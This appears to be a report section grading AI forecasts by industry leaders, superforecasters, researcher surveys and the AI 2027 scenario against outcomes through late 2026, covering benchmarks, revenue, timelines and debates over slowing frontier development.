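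The charge fits Huang best. In 2024 he said that AGI might mean doing well on every test, and in 2026 he said that AI had achieved it for many tasks. The charge also fits Brockman if OpenAI still uses its charter's definition of AGI, because he says the company has reached AGI with a model that doesn't meet that definition. He may be using the word in a personal sense, but he can't expect reporters to understand it that way when he tells them "Welcome to the AGI era" at a product launch as the company's president.

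### Do critics raise it?

The opposite complaint is that people stop counting an ability as intelligence once AI learns it. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if people could not tell its conversation from a person's. Stratechery's interviewer remarked that AI passed that point a long time ago, and hardly anyone now treats it as the test of AGI. Something similar has happened with ARC Prize's tests. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, by which time attention had moved to its successor, ARC-AGI-3.

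Brockman described how this happens inside OpenAI. By the time the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022, its staff had been using GPT-4 for months and saw only flaws in the older model behind ChatGPT. They couldn't imagine that anyone would want it, but millions of people did. Those who work with AI every day probably get used to each advance fastest, and critics of AI are as prone to this as its developers.

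But it is often right to replace a test. A test samples the ability people care about, and if a model passes while still lacking that ability, the sample was poor. Conversation turned out to be easier to imitate than Turing expected. It would be unreasonable to call a system AGI because it passed Turing's 1950 test if it can't do a bookkeeper's job.

A fair critic sets the standard before the result comes in. Hassabis was asking for continual learning, long-term planning and consistency in February 2026, months before the autumn's proofs, and Ng proposed his test of several days' professional work in January, so neither raised his standard in response to the proofs. A critic who had said that only a true general intelligence could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and who now says that proofs are just symbol-pushing, has raised the standard after the result.

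## Have industry leaders forecast worse than independent forecasters?

Industry leaders have probably not been worse than independent forecasters at predicting what AI can do. They have usually named dates that were too early, while AI researchers and professional forecasters have usually expected slower progress than there was. On one famous question, the researchers and forecasters were about 28 years too late. Independent forecasters have done better so far on jobs and the wider economy. The comparison is rough, because nobody has put the same questions to both groups and scored the answers in the same way.

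### A tournament that ended before ChatGPT

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitics and economics. The other 89 were experts on AI or on other dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

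By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
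| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups missed on all four questions for the same reason: they underestimated how fast language models would improve. It is fairer to count this as one large mistake, which was worse among the superforecasters, than as four separate ones. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, and the experts' at about 1 in 500.

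Superforecasters and experts both expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, so neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual was no more accurate than a simple rule that extends the current trend.

The forecasters had a good excuse for their errors, because they stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the leaders' predictions in this report date from 2024 or later, and someone forecasting in 2025 knew far more about language models.

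The tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five experts answered. The superforecasters' long-range views on AGI were not very stable. In a survey soon afterwards, about 26% of them gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072.

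The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between how accurately people forecast short-term questions and what they believed about existential risk. Short-term accuracy therefore doesn't help us tell whose long-term forecasts of that risk are right.

### Forecasts for 2025

The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the actual outcomes.

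| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning problems (1 is a human expert's level) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

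These forecasts were good, but the starting scores make them look better than they were, because OpenAI's o3 raised the records to 24% on FrontierMath and about 72% on SWE-bench around the time people were answering.

The respondents were independent of the AI companies' leaders but hardly neutral. The organisers found most of them through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, which is close to the leaders' view. However, those who expected this by 2030 did no better on the 2025 questions, which included benchmark scores, than those who expected it later.

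They were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons, but it did. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

### Almost everyone underestimated revenue

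Their largest error was underestimating the annualised revenue of the leading AI companies. They expected only a little over half of what the companies reached. Other forecasters also underestimated it.

| Forecaster | What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027* | Leading AI company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
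| *AI 2027* | Leading AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Todd | Leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Open; he suspects it is too high |

Part of the survey's error came from its starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, when it actually grew almost fivefold. Even tripling that total of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

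Outsiders underestimated the industry's strong growth, but projections for OpenAI, its best-known company, were too optimistic. In October 2026 TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion less than previously projected, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry, superforecasters and the public since mid-2025. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), found that the vast majority of forecasts "fall far short" of AI leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

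The panel's forecasts were also too low. In August 2025, Todd, who joined the panel, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the others' forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. That was well above the average forecast, but the best model had already scored 53% by the end of 2025.

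The panel's forecast looks especially weak on FrontierMath, because the AI Digest respondents had forecast the end-of-2025 result almost perfectly months earlier, with less information. Unless the two surveys used different versions of the test, a group of enthusiasts did much better than a panel with stronger credentials.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected the longest horizon by the end of the year to be 3.4 hours, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

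Respondents to the same survey forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. If the horizon was about 5.4 hours in November, as estimated earlier, it would reach eight hours in the first few months of 2027 on either the fast or the slow trend.

Panel members have slowly raised their estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040. On a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century and 9 a technology of the millennium, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Their median date for AGI is now 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

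Those medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups consider 80% likely. The experts' answers also imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Yet in *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's organisers had reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario where, by 2030, AI outcompetes any software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cancer cures on its own. These two estimates are hard to reconcile. Averages and medians can differ, and one reader argued that the organisers had misreported the scenario answers. The wording of the question may also have changed the answers, as it often does in surveys about AGI.

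Individual forecasters can revise their forecasts faster than panels can. In January 2026 Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By March she thought her forecasts about software were much too conservative. Her January forecast now looks quite accurate, since METR measured up to 27 hours in November, although on a new set of tasks.

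### Researchers' own surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers about AI's future several times since 2016. The 352 who responded in 2016 did well at first. In 2023, Asterisk graded their forecasts of specific milestones and found six too early and six too late.

The forecasts in the next survey, in the summer of 2022, were poor. Nine milestones were met earlier than the median forecast and none were met later. Eight fell outside the range that respondents had been 90% sure of. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, met five milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years. They also forecast that a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker would arrive in 2027, but the judges thought one already had in 2019.

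Asterisk suggests that people answer such questions by how hard a task sounds, giving a task of medium difficulty five or ten years whatever the year of the survey. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted dates moved later by a median of three years. That is a ratio of 0.5 on the measure used earlier for Musk and Hassabis, where 0 means the date stayed the same and 1 means it moved a year later with each year that passed.

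Progress soon led researchers to forecast earlier dates. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, after moving by one year in the previous six. But the answer still depended on how the question was asked. Researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance gave answers implying 17 years, while those asked for the probability by particular years gave answers implying 34.

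The worst miss was by more than 1,000 researchers, whose median forecast in December 2024 was that AI would solve a problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI took 21 months rather than 30 years. The forecast was off by a factor of about 17, a much larger error than any Amodei or Altman has made in a short-horizon prediction.

Other groups had been less pessimistic, but their forecasts were still too late. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, from only 17 participants. That question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so part of the predicted wait was for peer review. Todd himself had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

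### "Pure fantasy"

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected something like this. In July 2025 he said AI-based "world-class mathematicians" were likely to emerge within a year. Todd reports that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Schmidt's forecast was right, or off by at most a few months. An OpenAI model disproved a major conjecture in geometry in May 2026, ten months after he spoke, and OpenAI published hundreds of results in October, fifteen months after he spoke. The later date applies if one disproof isn't enough to make a world-class mathematician. By either date, Schmidt was far closer than the researchers surveyed seven months before he spoke, and Marcus was wrong.

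Marcus (2026) responded to the October results with different objections in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*. He complained that OpenAI had not explained its procedure or how often it failed, and said the system might be a real step towards AGI or might have no generality outside mathematics. These objections are reasonable, and an AI can be a superb mathematician without being AGI. But they don't justify his verdict on Schmidt, whose forecast was about mathematicians and programmers.

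One exchange is too little evidence to establish a track record. Marcus had also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of ten challenges by the end of 2025, and jessicata graded that prediction correct.

### How to grade a scenario

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, needs a different kind of grading because it describes a whole course of events. In the story, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and the leading company has superintelligence by the end of that year. Most of the important dates have not passed, so its authors measure how fast the world is moving along the path they described:

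pace = progress made since the start / progress predicted by the same date

For example, in the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to only 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about 0.2 times the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, so its pace was above 1.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. If each prediction counts equally, the average is 75% and the median 84%, but AI Futures Project preferred to average over categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Todd reports that by August, with more of 2026 to judge, its estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%.

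The scenario's takeoff begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from December 2027 to mid-2029. At 80%, it would run from June 2027 to September 2028. In February, the scenario's authors expected later dates than these because they thought growth in computing power and research staff would slow.

They also judged most of the story's descriptions to be on track, including that of agents that impress in demonstrations but often bungle ordinary tasks. They admitted that the leading companies were closer together than in the story, and that Grok's "MechaHitler" episode was arguably the kind of extreme incident they had expected not to see again.

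Authors who grade their own work may be generous, and the result depends heavily on the measures chosen. Naam compared the task lengths in *AI 2027* with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside the companies. At 80% success, the scenario's task lengths were 111 and 114 times as long. That gap is nearly seven doublings, or about two years at METR's recent rate. Measured by real work, then, progress is further behind *AI 2027* than the headline pace suggests.

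Even so, few forecasts as detailed as AI 2027 have come so close to what happened. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors also deserve credit for checking their predictions. Kokotajlo has evaluated his 2021 essay predicting what 2026 would look like, according to Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Heads of AI companies rarely review their own forecasts in this way.

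### What the authors actually expected

AI 2027's team saw 2027 as close to the most likely single year for AGI, not as the median, but the title led many people to think that the team considered AGI more likely than not by then. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the work began, 2028 by publication, and about 2030 in early 2026. Eli Lifland, who wrote much of the forecasting material, had forecast superhuman coding for 2030 and later forecast a slightly easier milestone for 2032.

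In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that journalists reported his dates as Kokotajlo's. The graphs on the front page of the project's forecasting model used Lifland's assumptions and were labeled with his name, but Kokotajlo was better known. The project switched the display to Kokotajlo's numbers to prevent the confusion.

The reading list of 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* includes a news headline about a leading expert delaying the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". That wording makes an ordinary revision sound like a failed doomsday prediction. The expert, Kokotajlo, had moved his median by about two years and his most likely year by less, and he still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

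The team then moved its forecasts earlier, and by autumn 2026 all its members expected superhuman AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Moving a median later in 2025 and earlier in 2026 is the right response if progress first disappoints and then speeds up, but it makes the team's current dates look less solid, since they could change again in another year.

### Were the leaders only slightly too optimistic?

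In October 2026 Todd compared the forecasts of several groups with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Mostly, only company leaders had been too optimistic, "and only a little". If a leader said something would happen in six months, it would probably take six to 18 months.

The finding depends heavily on which claims count. Five of the claims already graded here make a small test.

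| Claim | Time allowed | Time taken | Taken ÷ allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code (merged code at Anthropic) | 6 months | Probably 14 to 19 months | 2.3 to 3.2 |
| Schmidt, July 2025: world-class AI mathematicians | 12 months | 10 to 15 months | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025: AI writes most of the code for Meta's AI projects | 18 months | Probably 18 months or less | 1 or less |
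| Altman, January 2025: agents join the workforce (strict version) | 12 months | At least 23 months | At least 1.9 |
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one person | 21 months | At least 31 months | At least 1.5 |

Three of the five predictions fit Todd's range of one to three times the stated period, or nearly do. The other two are still open, which shows a weakness in his method. If a prediction made during an 18-month review takes five years to come true, it will still be open when the review ends. Unless Todd allows for such predictions, the average delay will look shorter than it is.

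Allowing leaders three times as long as they predicted is also generous. By that standard, Musk's prediction for the end of 2025 wouldn't fail until the middle of 2029. If we instead allow for leaders being up to a year late, his deadline becomes the end of December 2026, and he will almost certainly miss that too.

The difference matters even more for AGI. In October 2026 Hassabis said AGI was two to three years away. Adding up to a year to his range gives late 2028 to late 2030, while multiplying it by one to three gives late 2028 to late 2035. Todd's finding comes from short predictions, where the two methods give similar answers, so we can't use it to choose between them for AGI.

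### Why another review found the opposite

Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata, concluded in her yearly review that predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated progress. Of the eleven she graded, eight were too optimistic, one was partly correct, Marcus's was correct, and her own was too pessimistic.

This conflicts with Todd's account less than it seems to, because Taylor asked whether something had happened by its predicted date and counted near misses as false. For example, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but AI solved one about nine months later. By Todd's standard, McLau did far better than the thousand researchers who said 2054.

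Taylor and Todd also reviewed different people's predictions. Only two of the eleven predictions Taylor graded came from heads of large AI companies, Musk and Amodei. Most of the others came from researchers and online commentators. She also graded them before the rapid progress of 2026, while Todd wrote just after a run of AI successes in mathematics. A review written a year earlier or later might have been less favorable to the optimists.

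Taylor's collection also leans towards optimism, as she acknowledges, because someone who thinks little will change has less reason to post about it.

Tournaments and panels have a bias in the other direction. Everyone answers a set list of questions, and people with no strong view fall back on caution. Many of the questions are about benchmarks, which tend to cover skills that developers can measure and train. If AI improves fastest at those skills, forecasters will appear to underestimate progress more than they would on a broader list. The same panels were right not to expect large effects on employment or GDP by now, which their scores on benchmark questions don't reflect.

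AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that records the "loudest" predictions, shows how much the success rate depends on which forecasts are counted. By September it had settled five. The forecast of gold at the Mathematical Olympiad came true, but Hinton's on radiologists, Amodei's on code, Musk's on superhuman AI and Altman's on agents did not. Including three others that came true (Zuckerberg's about Meta's code, Schrittwieser's about eight-hour tasks and OpenAI's about small discoveries) raises the share from one in five to four in eight.

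### Do short dates just raise money?

Critics of the industry have a simple explanation for early dates. AI companies need enormous sums from investors, who will pay more for a company that expects AGI in three years than for one that expects it in thirty. Thane Ruthenis, whose prediction is in Taylor's collection, wrote that the companies' timelines probably had "~nothing to do with what will actually happen". (Ruthenis still thought AGI unlikely to take much longer than the 2030s.)

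Financial incentives could well explain why the errors lean towards early dates, but they don't explain all the predictions. Legg settled on 2028 by 2011, when there was little to gain from saying so. OpenAI had an incentive to promise investors great discoveries in 2026, but forecast "very small" ones. Another, innocent explanation for the early dates is that people who think AGI is near are more likely to start a company to build it.

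Defenders reply that leaders, unlike outsiders, see models before release and know how the next training run is going. That should help with forecasts a few months ahead, but much less with forecasts for 2030. Amodei was still wrong about code at his own company, where his information was best.

Some leaders have also asked governments to slow them down, which suggests that their urgency is not only a sales pitch. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. He also suggested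 waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. The criticism has some merit. Anthropic can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a start-up can, and Amodei opposes a general pause. Warning that a product may be too powerful also advertises it, and Anthropic sold its shares to the public that same month.

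But a compulsory wait would most hold back whichever company is ahead, which is often Anthropic. People with less to gain also share the concern. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This makes it less likely that executives invented the danger. It is little evidence for the dates they forecast, because someone can want a slowdown while thinking AGI is twenty years off.

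The accuracy record can't settle whether industry leaders are sincere. A leader who sincerely expects rapid progress and one who exaggerates to sell a product would both name early dates, and both would usually miss them. If both were equally likely to miss by a year, a miss of that size would be no evidence of whether the leader was sincere. A correct forecast doesn't prove sincerity either, since an insincere forecast can turn out right by luck.

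Better evidence would come from leaders' private forecasts, if they became public, and from how leaders respond when their predictions fail. Altman said in September that a year earlier he had not thought superintelligence was near, which is hard to reconcile with his public statements from that earlier time. Amodei told an interviewer that his prediction about code was "absolutely true" at Anthropic, and qualified the claim only when pressed. Both are reasons for some distrust, though people also misremember and speak loosely.

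Honest mistakes should also shrink with feedback, so predictions that stay equally wrong for years may be a sales pitch that still works. Musk's predictions haven't become more cautious after years of feedback, but he made the same kind of mistake about driverless cars, and he may just be persistently optimistic.
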